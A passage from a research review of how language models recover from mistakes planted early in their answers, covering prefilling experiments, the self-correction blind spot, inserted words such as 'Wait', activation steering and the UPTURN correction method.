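| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

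Wrong arithmetic did the most harm, almost entirely in small models. In one problem, the partial solution added 42 and 14 buttons and got 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27, carrying the error forward as Qwen3-8B did with its wrong counter in Serval's experiment. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and calculated the right value. GPT-5.2 and the other two commercial models at the right of the table made few mistakes, though all three now have successors. With 100 problems per test, a difference of one or two points could be chance.

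The changes of unit were not really errors. One solution correctly converted 160 minutes into 9,600 seconds, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer in seconds although the question asked for minutes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that many of their questions didn't specify a unit, so some answers they marked wrong may have been acceptable.

A false claim could also do harm even if the model didn't adopt it. In a problem about daily squats, three correct steps were followed by a remark that the problem's author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use that equation, but it reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

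The paper doesn't print its prompt or specify whether the partial solution was in the user's turn or the model's. The replies suggest it was in the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, corrected a figure "as incorrectly stated in the partial solution", which is how one would refer to supplied material. If so, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal mainly tested whether models catch mistakes in work someone else gave them, which may be easier than catching the same mistakes in their own answers.

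### Why one study finds a trap and another finds recovery

The two studies of reasoning models were designed very differently. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved and, except in the rewording test, added or replaced one step in a chain that had led to the right answer. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* used problems that the model often got wrong and openings that had already led to failure. A model can be very good at rejecting a single false step and still do badly after a poor start to a hard problem.

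The surrounding text probably matters too. An injected error usually contradicts the correct reasoning before it, so the model can check the error against that reasoning, but a natural error often follows from what came before. If a model writes "a third of 240" because it has misunderstood what "the rest" means, the earlier sentences may reflect the same misunderstanding. If they do, rereading them won't help, and the model may misread the question again if it goes back to it. This explanation fits both results, but to test it, researchers would have to place both kinds of error at the same points in the same problems.

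The trap study is closer to ordinary use, where the mistakes are the model's own and tend to occur on problems that are hard for it. But the study took openings only from failed answers, so it doesn't show how often answers start badly. The injected errors also resemble something that happens in everyday use, when a search result, a program's output or a user's draft introduces a false statement into otherwise sound work.

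### Text that the model did not write

A planted sentence may stand out because it is false or because the model would not have written it. Wang and colleagues study prefill awareness, a model's ability to distinguish supplied text from its own. They also measure what they call prefill resistance, the tendency of a continuation to move away from the supplied text and back toward what the model would normally write, perhaps with a phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider". A model could therefore recover from a planted mistake without recognising it as a mistake.

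Von Recum and colleagues also added correct steps from another model, which serve as a control. After one such step, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on. Evidently, unfamiliar text can trigger doubt even when it is true. But correct steps increased doubt less than false or irrelevant ones did, so the models responded to the content as well as the style.

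Rewording seems to have been easier to detect from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell altered chains from unaltered ones. The classifiers were 99.6 percent accurate on reworded chains, considerably more than on most other changes. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a chain was reworded, but not that the model uses that information when it writes.

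*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which argues that models recognise their own text after the later stages of training, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had written the beginning of its response. The prompt told the model that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had done so, and asked it to answer a question, look for signs of this and give a verdict. This test measures what a model can detect when told what to look for, but most experiments with planted errors include no such instructions.

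### Which models researchers can test

Most closed models no longer allow a true prefilling test. Like the recent Claude models described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 rejects prefilled answers, according to *Model Migration Guide*, a repackaged copy of Anthropic's instructions for developers. Claude Opus 4.7 does too, judging by an error message quoted in a user's forum post (cormierjohn, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*). Older Claude models accepted prefilling, but not with extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons before answering, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*. Outside researchers therefore couldn't use prefilling to plant a mistake in that reasoning.

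Software can also change such a test without the researcher noticing. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces that the company's tools now add a user message whenever a conversation ends with the model's turn and the model doesn't accept prefilling. This prevents an error message, but it also ends the unfinished answer, so the model starts a new turn after the planted mistake instead of continuing the sentence that contains it.

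### Prose, tone and agreement

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer. Some of it covers science and logic as well as mathematics, and Garcia included 150 commonsense questions with answers such as "grateful", but a grader could still mark each answer right or wrong. Few experiments plant a false date in a biography, or begin a reply by agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and then measure the effect on the rest of the answer. The closest test of agreement used false claims attributed to a problem's author, and those claims concerned only arithmetic.

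Opinions and tone are also harder to test. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may abandon a planted political opinion because it conflicts with the character its developers trained into it, and may refuse to continue a harmful statement because of its content. Neither reaction shows that the model detected a mistake. After a rude or flattering first sentence, there is no correct answer for the model to return to, so researchers would have to compare the rest of its reply with what it writes after a neutral opening.

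## Why do models correct a user's mistake but not the same mistake of their own?

Most language models point out the mistake when a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but many leave it uncorrected when the same sentence appears in their own unfinished answer. The self-correction blind spot measures this difference, which matters for early-token errors because those errors always appear in the model's own answer.

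### What happened when models reviewed their answers

Early studies of self-correction had a model check an answer it had already finished. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. The researchers also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Some lowered accuracy less than others, but none raised it.

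Earlier studies had reported gains because their software checked the model's answers against the correct ones and stopped the review as soon as one matched. This way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7 percent. But the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one, and on multiple-choice questions even random second guesses raise the score if they replace only wrong answers.

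A model that is usually right has little to gain from a review and a lot to lose. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of its wrong answers that the review fixes and s the share of its right answers that the review spoils. Its new accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × f − a × s

so the review helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 at 95.5 percent, that means the review must be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues conclude that models fail at this because they can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

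### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake in each chain and almost always agreed on where it was. For the fifth, closing brackets in the right order, a program did most of the marking.

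Models did much worse at finding the mistakes. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, gave the right location in 52.9 percent of cases when the researchers asked about one step at a time, and in 39.8 percent when they asked about the whole chain at once. Having it reason about each step didn't help overall, partly because the extra checks gave it more chances to find fault with a correct chain.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once it was located, the researchers deleted the marked first wrong step and everything after it. They had the model rewrite that step until it differed from the original, with at most eight tries, and then finish the chain. Of the chains about swapped objects that had ended in a wrong answer, 43.9 percent ended in a right one after this procedure, compared with 20.4 percent when the model restarted from a random step. For the bracket task, the figures were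 18.1 and 5.2 percent.

This test is easier than the title suggests, because the mistake was no longer in the prefix and the model never had to overrule it. A model that can write a better step once the mistake is removed may still fail to say the step was wrong when it remains in the prefix.

Reasoning models have since become much better at finding mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues tested several on the same chains. The table shows how often, in percent, each model located the first mistake exactly for three of the five tasks.

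| Model | Brackets | Logical deduction | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 53.2 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 64.3 |

The jump from 17.1 percent for GPT-4 to 88.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 is real, but it somewhat overstates the improvement. GPT-4's scores match those Tyen and colleagues got by asking about the whole chain at once. When they asked about each step separately, on a smaller sample, GPT-4 scored 44.3 percent on brackets. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4 on two of the three tasks in the table, and even o3 missed more than a third of the mistakes in word sorting. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models also had trouble locating errors in students' solutions,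 even when given a correct solution.

All of these scores concern text the experimenters gave the model to inspect. They don't measure how the model would react to the same mistake in an answer it was still writing.

### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made that comparison. In one condition, the user asks a question and the model's unfinished turn already contains a mistake. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the mistake, and the model replies in a new turn. The wording is identical. The blind spot is then

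1 − (success with the error in the model's turn) / (success with the error in the user's turn)

where success means reaching the correct final answer. For example, one version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 55.6 percent of problems when the error was the user's and 36.3 percent when it was the model's own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.35, so moving the error into the model's turn cost it about a third of its successes.

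The division is meant to distinguish models that can't correct a mistake from models that can but don't. A model that can't do the arithmetic will fail to correct both the user's mistake and its own, so the ratio will be close to 1 and the blind spot close to zero.

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models on three sets of problems. The models either had not been trained to reason or had their thinking mode turned off. The success rates below are averages over the 14 models, and the last column applies the formula to those averages.

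| Set | Kind of mistake | Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Wrong answer to a trivial question | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | A wrong step that GPT-4.1 planted in a school mathematics solution | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | A mistake that a language model really made on a harder problem | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% |

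The average blind spot in the paper was 64.5 percent, but individual models were far above or below it. Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the trivial mistakes in its own turns, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4 percent.

The effect also appears outside mathematics and in a commercial model. On the chains about swapped objects, Qwen3-14B succeeded 99.6 percent of the time when the mistake was the user's and 9.6 percent when the mistake was its own. Claude Sonnet 4, an older commercial model that still accepted prefilling, had an average blind spot of 41.4 percent.

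Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They changed steps in models' chains of thought and found robust correction across a range of open-weight models, including some without training in long reasoning. The two findings can both be true, because a blind spot means only that a model corrects its own errors less often than the same errors from a user. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, has a blind spot but still recovered from 58 percent of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn. The point at which the mistake appears may also matter, since a model still has reasoning to do after a wrong step in the middle of a chain, but not after answering a trivial question with "The answer is 3".

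### Is it about whose mistake it is?

The benchmark is hard to interpret because the model has to write a reply when the mistake is in the user's message, but can end its turn when the mistake is its own. If its own text already sounds finished, the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. In the paper's example about 1 + 1, the model stops. It may have stopped because answers usually end there, and not because it treats its own statements as more trustworthy than the user's.

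Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the speaker and the position in the conversation independently, and so limits the claims to "conversational role". A third condition could help separate them by placing the mistake in a completed model turn, followed by a neutral user message such as "Go on". If the model corrected itself there, the obstacle would be the unfinished turn and not the authorship.

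The condition where the mistake appears in the user's message may also overstate how well models notice mistakes. Every planted answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that reworks any problem a user sends would often succeed without noticing the mistake. The snowballing experiment had a similar weakness, but it matters less here because on the two larger sets the model has to produce the correct number, and saying "No" isn't enough.

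### What the training data leaves out

Tsui attributes this difference to training data, which contains many replies that correct someone else's mistake but few answers in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. People who write example answers for training polish them first, and people who rate answers prefer the ones without mistakes.

To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in several training sets. In OpenAssistant and four other ordinary sets, the median example had none, and 95 percent of examples had at most one. In OpenThoughts3, which consists of reasoning models' output, the median was 170. The counts are per example, so long reasoning chains would contain more of almost any word, and "But" and "However" have many uses besides correction. Still, because the median in the ordinary sets is zero, they contain few examples of correction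 for a model to learn from.

Training a model on the missing material provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, which reduced its average blind spot by 76.0 percent.

| Set | Error in user's turn, before → after | Error in model's turn, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
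| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

Part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's mistakes on the first two sets, which lowers the denominator. With the old denominator, the GSM8K-SC figure would be 44 percent instead of 35. Most of the reduction is still a real improvement, because the model's success at correcting mistakes in its own turn rose steeply on all three sets.

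More than 98 percent of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model can't simply have learned more arithmetic. It seems to have learned a habit that carries over between subjects. Based on a control run on the same examples, Tsui credits much of the effect to the corrections in them. The text left in the control still included passages that ruled out wrong multiple-choice options, which is also a kind of correction.

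Missing examples can't fully explain the blind spot in models that have several modes. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4 percent of errors in its own turn with thinking on and 4.5 percent with thinking off, using the same parameters. It had learned to correct itself, but the chat format determined whether it did. Across the reasoning models in the benchmark, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative, which means that a model corrected slightly more of its own errors than of the user's.

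### A direction for whose turn it is

If the role makes such a difference, the model's activations should contain some trace of it. Tsui looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One can treat a token's activations at a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each problem, Tsui recorded this point at the last token of the mistake, once with the mistake in the model's turn and once in the user's, and averaged the differences:

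d = average of (h_model's turn − h_user's turn)

The result is a vector pointing from "the user wrote this" to "the model wrote this". Vectors from different problem sets pointed in similar directions, which suggests they reflect the role (user or model) more than the content of the mistakes.

The next experiment pushed the activations back along the arrow while the model processed a mistake in its own turn. This technique, called steering, leaves the text unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's success on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9 to 25.8 percent at a moderate strength and to 31.4 percent at a higher one. An equally large push in a random direction left it at 1.9 percent at the moderate strength, and a push in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's success on the same set rose from 19.0 to 31.4 percent and then to 60.8 percent.

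The steering vector was derived from GSM8K-SC but also worked on other datasets. On the trivial questions, it raised Llama's score from 13.6 to 48.6 percent, but the score fell back to 27.3 percent at the strongest setting. At that setting, the model sometimes wrote the marker for a new assistant turn before correcting the mistake, as if it were replying to its own earlier words. Steering made no clear difference to Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already only 18 percent.

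So the role causally affects whether these two models correct themselves. But steering rarely closed the gap. Llama reached 31.4 percent on GSM8K-SC, less than half of the 65.2 percent it reached when the errors were the user's. Steering also can't show whether authorship or the unfinished turn is responsible, because the direction comes from the same two conditions, which differ in both respects. Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent while hardly moving the activations along this direction, so there is also another route to correction.

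### Mistakes the models made themselves

All the results so far use mistakes that experimenters chose. Tsui also used natural errors from two existing collections, which three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and not corrected. Tsui then gave each model its own mistake as if the user had made it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised the figures in one collection to between 10.5 and 12.5 percent.

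The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected answers that the models had left uncorrected. Success in the model's own turn is therefore zero by definition, and the formula would give a blind spot of 100 percent whenever a model caught any errors in the user's turn. The success rate in the user's turn is more useful, and Tsui calls it a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The other 90 percent or so are ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the knowledge or may have failed to use it in the user's turn as well.

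Even the lower bound is uncertain, because a model that gets a second try will sometimes succeed by luck, without having noticed its first mistake. Asking the same question again without the mistake in the context would show how often that happens. The samples are also small. One rate, 5.3 percent, is based on 76 errors and has a margin of error of about five points either way.

The planted mistakes were much easier to fix than natural errors because most of them were in problems the models could solve, whereas natural errors are concentrated where a model is weak. The 64.5 percent figure measures how much of a model's success at correcting fixable mistakes disappears when those mistakes move from the user's message to the model's own output. It therefore doesn't show what share of their own mistakes models miss in ordinary use. It also differs from the share they missed in the benchmark,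 which was about 50 percent for the trivial questions and 80 percent for the other two sets.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and leaves 200 wrong. If it would fix 8 percent of those when they were presented as the user's, it would fix 16. Someone who mistook 64.5 percent for a failure rate in normal use might expect it to fix 129.

### A theory from linear algebra

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to have derived the blind spot mathematically. They argue that a mistake disturbs the model's internal state. On their account, the model can detect and correct the mistake if the disturbance fades as it generates more text, but not if the disturbance persists or grows.

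They describe the state at token t by a list of numbers h_t and multiply together the matrices J_t that give each state's response to a small change in the one before:

F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks every small disturbance to nothing, but if ρ is 1 or more, at least one disturbance persists. A model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, according to the central theorem.

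The mathematics of ρ is standard, so the theory depends on how well its assumptions fit a language model. It assumes that each token's state equals the previous token's state plus an update, but a transformer adds updates from one layer to the next at the same token. A new token starts from its own embedding and draws on earlier tokens through attention, so the chain of matrices doesn't describe how an error passes from one token to the next.

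The proof also assumes that the model can't detect a disturbance that persists. Persistence could just as easily make the disturbance detectable, since a later check needs some trace of a mistake to find and retract it.

In Tsui's benchmark, experimenters wrote both the user's mistakes and those attributed to the model, and the model reads both as tokens in its context. The experiment that measured the blind spot therefore lacks the distinction that Petrova and Vejsiu use to explain it. They treat a user's mistake as fixed text that the model reads and the model's own mistake as a disturbance inside it, which is the most damaging assumption in their explanation.

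A second theorem states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its effect on the state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The proof, however, derives the opposite inequality before asserting this one. The blind spot is supposed to occur when ρ ≥ 1, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" there. Their illustration with "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, but under their first theorem there is no blind spot at that value. They also say that the threshold recovers the 89.3 percent reduction, but a threshold can only predict whether a word triggers correction, not the size of a reduction.

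They report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2 percent. The central theorem can't make such predictions, since it too gives only two results, "blind" or "not blind". The figure comes from a straight line they fitted to the measurements, so it is a calibration. The fit is also less impressive than it sounds because the text models fall into two clusters, with blind spots of 61 to 70 percent for those trained on examples and 8 to 14 percent for those trained by reinforcement learning. Guessing 65 percent for the first group and 11 percent for the second, without calculating ρ, would be off by at most five points.

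Some of the measurements are doubtful. The paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5 percent for its four text models, but that is Tsui's average for 14 mostly different models. The rates the paper lists for each of its four models average about 36 percent. It reports a blind spot of 6.9 percent after adding "Wait", which is exactly 64.5 percent reduced by 89.3 percent. These numbers look like Tsui's results carried over rather than new measurements. A real test would fit the line on some models and then predict the blind spots of others, including models whose ρ is high despite reinforcement learning or low without it.

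## Does the word "Wait" after a mistake make the model fix it?

Writing "Wait" after a model's mistake and letting the model continue is a simple way to make it reconsider. When Tsui did this on Self-Correction Bench, where the mistake is in the model's unfinished turn, the average blind spot fell by 89.3 percent without any training. Some other researchers found that the word added about one percentage point, and others found that it worked no better than the word "turtle". The effect depends on the kind of model and on what comes before "Wait".

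### How one word could start a check

A language model learns from its training text what usually follows a given passage. Text often ends after "The answer is 3.", but if "Wait" comes next, the text usually continues, often by re-examining the answer. Adding "Wait" therefore makes the model more likely to check its answer, although the word contains no information about the mistake.

Tsui suggests that models learn this association in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. According to von Recum and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2025) used similar planted mistakes to find out when self-reflection first appears during pretraining. If self-reflection appears during pretraining, "Wait" could work even in models that haven't been trained to reason at length.

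The averaging rule for prefix values limits what an inserted word can do. Let p be the probability that the model would have written "Wait" at this point anyway. Let V_wait be the prefix value after "Wait" and V_other the average value after all other tokens. Without the insertion, the prefix value is p × V_wait + (1 − p) × V_other, so inserting the word changes it by

gain = (1 − p) × (V_wait − V_other)

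Suppose the model succeeds 80 percent of the time after "Wait" (V_wait) and 20 percent of the time after other continuations (V_other). Inserting "Wait" then adds 59 percentage points if the model would have written it 2 percent of the time anyway, but only 6 if it would have written it 90 percent of the time. The gain is also small if the other continuations usually succeed, and it is negative if "Wait" leads the model to discard something correct.

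### Models that do not reason first

Tsui added "Wait", "But" or "However" after the planted mistakes and had the same 14 models continue. The table shows how often they reached the correct answer.

| Set | Nothing added | "Wait" | "But" | "However" | Mistake in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (trivial questions) | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% | 88.1% |
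| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 62.0% |

Averaged over the three sets, accuracy rose from 29 to 75 percent with "Wait", so the models must have been able to correct many of the mistakes they had left alone without it. "But" and "However" did almost as well as "Wait" on the trivial questions but scored about 19 points lower on GSM8K-SC. One possible reason is that they can introduce any contrast, while "Wait" more often comes before a check.

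Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's mean accuracy from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, almost the same as the 90.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer. Qwen3-14B with thinking off rose from 11.7 to 86.8 percent, slightly above its 84.3 percent with thinking on.

The comparison with R1 probably favors "Wait" unfairly, because every answer was limited to 1,024 tokens and reasoning models often need more on hard problems. It also covers only recovery from a planted mistake, so DeepSeek-V3 with an added "Wait" might still do much worse than R1 on problems it has to solve from the beginning.

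The token limit does not explain the gains from "Wait". When Tsui raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on PRM800K-SC, no model's result with "Wait" changed by more than about five points. However, DeepSeek-V3 showed a gap at the higher limit that was not visible at the lower one. At 1,024 tokens, it corrected about 77 percent of the mistakes, both with "Wait" and when the mistakes were the user's. At 4,096 tokens, it corrected 82 percent with "Wait" and 94 percent when the mistakes were the user's. Some other models had a large gap at both limits. At 1,024 tokens, Phi-4 corrected 33 percent with "Wait" and 71 percent when the mistakes were the user's.

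The result on the trivial questions is weaker evidence that "Wait" makes a model check its answer than it may seem. Of the 286 questions, 142 ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and the planted answer is always the wrong one. A model could get all of these right by switching to the other number after "Wait", without checking anything. Switching can't explain the GSM8K-SC result, because there the model has to find one correct number among many.

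All three added words also signal an objection. But any added word keeps the model from ending its turn at the mistake, and writing more might be enough for it to correct the error. Adding an unrelated word would show how much of the gain comes from writing more.

### Models that already write "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" on their own. In Tsui's experiment, QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" after 72.5 percent of the mistakes in GSM8K-SC, so inserting the word in those cases would have changed nothing. DeepSeek-R1 more often began with "But", which can serve the same purpose.

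Von Recum and colleagues tested this on their logic problems by adding "Wait" after each of their seven changes. The table shows how many percentage points the word added to the share of problems solved, depending on how far into the chain the change came. A problem counted as solved if at least five of its eight continuations were correct.

| Text before "Wait" | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
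| Start of reasoning about another topic | +20.5 | +8.0 | +6.7 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +3.2 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Reworded chain | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Random characters | +2.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| False mathematical fact | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Wrong step | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Correct step by another model | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

At the earliest position, about two thirds of the total gain comes from passages of reasoning about another topic. These passages imitate how a reasoning model starts work, for example with "Okay, so I need to consider the various ways bias can be inadvertently introduced". A model may continue such a passage for a few sentences before writing that it has gone off track, and "Wait" probably makes it return to the problem sooner.

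Adding "Wait" after a wrong step could help only a little, because all but the smallest model already recovered nearly every time without it. The effect also varied between models. At the earliest position, EXAONE-Deep-32B, which the off-topic openings had disrupted badly, gained 10.9 points on average over all seven changes, while QwQ-32B gained 0.3.

The result for reworded chains supports the idea that expressions of doubt help models recover from mistakes. Rewording had removed most of these expressions and lowered accuracy, and adding a single "Wait" early in the chain restored some of the lost accuracy.

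### Mistakes that the reasoning leaves in place

Reasoning models sometimes give the right answer without correcting a mistake in their written reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its reasoning 42.7 percent of the time, while the DeepSeek models did so less than 6 percent of the time. Yet in 55 to 78 percent of cases, the DeepSeek models gave the correct final answer after reasoning that had ended with a wrong one. In one case, the reasoning arrived at $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct.

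Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. They found the same pattern on problems they had written themselves, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. The pattern also persisted when they hid the question. Another explanation is that the model adds 3 and 4 again while writing out its answer and gets 7 this time. Hiding the question would not rule this out, because the numbers are still in the reasoning.

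They also added "Wait" each time a model tried to stop reasoning, which could be long after the planted error. Accuracy rose for all four models, so the word can help even when it doesn't directly follow the mistake. But adding it also makes the model reason for longer, and it is hard to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the extra reasoning.

A second experiment links the word more closely to correction. Phan and colleagues averaged a model's activations over runs in which it had recovered from a planted error, then subtracted its average activations in ordinary runs. For the largest DeepSeek model, the tokens that the resulting vector made most likely included "Wait", "however" and "but". Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 77 to nearly 90 percent, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent.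 Adding the vector also improved results when the researchers were already inserting "Wait", so the models could correct more errors than they did with the word alone.

### "Wait", "Hmm" and "turtle"

All these mistakes were planted, whereas Jeon and colleagues used attempts in which Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, had failed an AIME 2026 problem on its own. They cut each attempt at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. Continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but in the paper's examples, the success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low.

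They then added text at each cut before the model continued. They tried "Wait", "Hmm", "turtle", "banana" and longer instructions such as "Solve with a different way." Success rates were similar for all of them and close to the rates with nothing added.

The same text worked much better in a new user turn. The software ended the model's turn at the cut, added the text as a user message and opened a new turn for the model. In one example, the researchers cut an attempt at a geometry problem about 17 percent of the way through. The model kept rechecking the same ideas, both when left alone and when "Resolve this concisely." was inserted into its own text. When the instruction came in a user message, the model started working through the problem again and reached the correct answer, 80.

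Jeon and colleagues suggest that a few words added after a long stretch of the model's own reasoning look like more of that reasoning, while a user's message looks like an outside instruction. But the message didn't need to contain an instruction. In a later test on three models, accuracy also improved when the user's message was "Turtle." or empty, although "Resolve this concisely." worked best. Much of the benefit must therefore come from ending one turn and starting another.

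The blind-spot benchmark leaves open whether a model fails to correct a mistake because the mistake is its own or because its turn is unfinished. The models do better after an empty user turn, even though the flawed reasoning is still their own. This suggests that the unfinished turn is the reason, at least for these models.

However, a new turn changes other things too. If the cut fell inside the model's reasoning, the software first added the marker that ends the reasoning. For the DeepSeek model, the software also started the new turn with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to write its solution directly. Such a solution is usually shorter, which matters when the length limit is tight.

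### Choosing where to cut

Jeon and colleagues turned this finding into a correction method called UPTURN. A small language model reads each finished attempt, and two very small networks use its output. The first estimates whether the attempt is wrong. If it looks wrong, the second chooses a paragraph break. The software then deletes everything after that break, adds "Resolve this concisely." as a user message and has the original model continue.

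To train the second network, the researchers cut failed attempts at up to eight paragraph breaks and sampled eight continuations from each break. The network learned to prefer the breaks whose continuations were most often correct. In effect, it learned to estimate the prefix value after a new user turn. This training requires only the correct final answers, so nobody has to mark where a mistake occurred.

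Across four reasoning models and six sets of math problems, the method raised mean accuracy from 37.1 to 55.3 percent. The chosen cuts did better than random cuts or starting again from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 12.7 to 19.3 points without further training. The researchers also trained a separate network to choose where to cut before inserting text in the model's own turn, but for every model this gave smaller gains than adding a new user turn.

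The baseline used 32 attempts per problem, while UPTURN used 16 attempts and up to 16 corrections. This makes it fair to compare the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which rose from 53.5 to 71.3 percent. Extra attempts don't raise an average, so the 37.1 percent is how often a single attempt succeeds within the length limit.

### How much of the gain comes from the length limit?

That limit was 8,192 tokens, which is tight for these models. In a timed run on AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's attempts averaged about 7,680 tokens, so many must have reached the limit. An attempt that reaches it without an answer counts as failed, even if nothing in the attempt is false. A request to be concise can help the model finish within the limit, whereas "Wait" prompts more reasoning, which uses up some of the remaining tokens.

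The appendix tests larger limits. The table shows UPTURN's lead over ordinary attempts in percentage points, averaged over the six sets of problems.

| Limit per attempt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | +14.1 | +16.9 | +30.3 |
| Twice as many | +5.3 | +5.0 | +18.2 |
| Three times as many | none | none | +7.0 |

For the two Qwen3 models, allowing three times as many tokens worked at least as well as using the method. Most of their gain at the original limit therefore probably came from finishing in time, not from repairing mistakes. The DeepSeek model still gained 7 points, but it writes especially long chains, and a higher limit might reduce that gain further. However, the network that chose the cuts was trained only with the original limit, so retraining it might improve the results at higher limits.

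Doubling the token limit also cut UPTURN's lead over the best competing correction method from 16.2 to 4.9 points. Jeon and colleagues compared it with methods including AlphaOne and CyclicReflex, which insert or encourage words such as "wait" throughout the reasoning. With up to 8,192 new tokens for each correction, average accuracy was 32.6 percent for AlphaOne, 35.7 for CyclicReflex and 59.8 for UPTURN. With twice as many tokens, it was 55.0, 57.2 and 62.2 percent. Ordinary attempts also gained more than 20 points from a doubled limit, so the reflection words may have contributed little to the improvement in AlphaOne and CyclicReflex.

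### Why "Wait" works in one test and not in another

Tsui inserted "Wait" where it had the best chance of working. Those models rarely check their own answers, so p was low. The mistake came directly before "Wait", and the models could fix most of these mistakes. They had little text to reread and enough room for a correction, so checking the last sentence or two could be enough.

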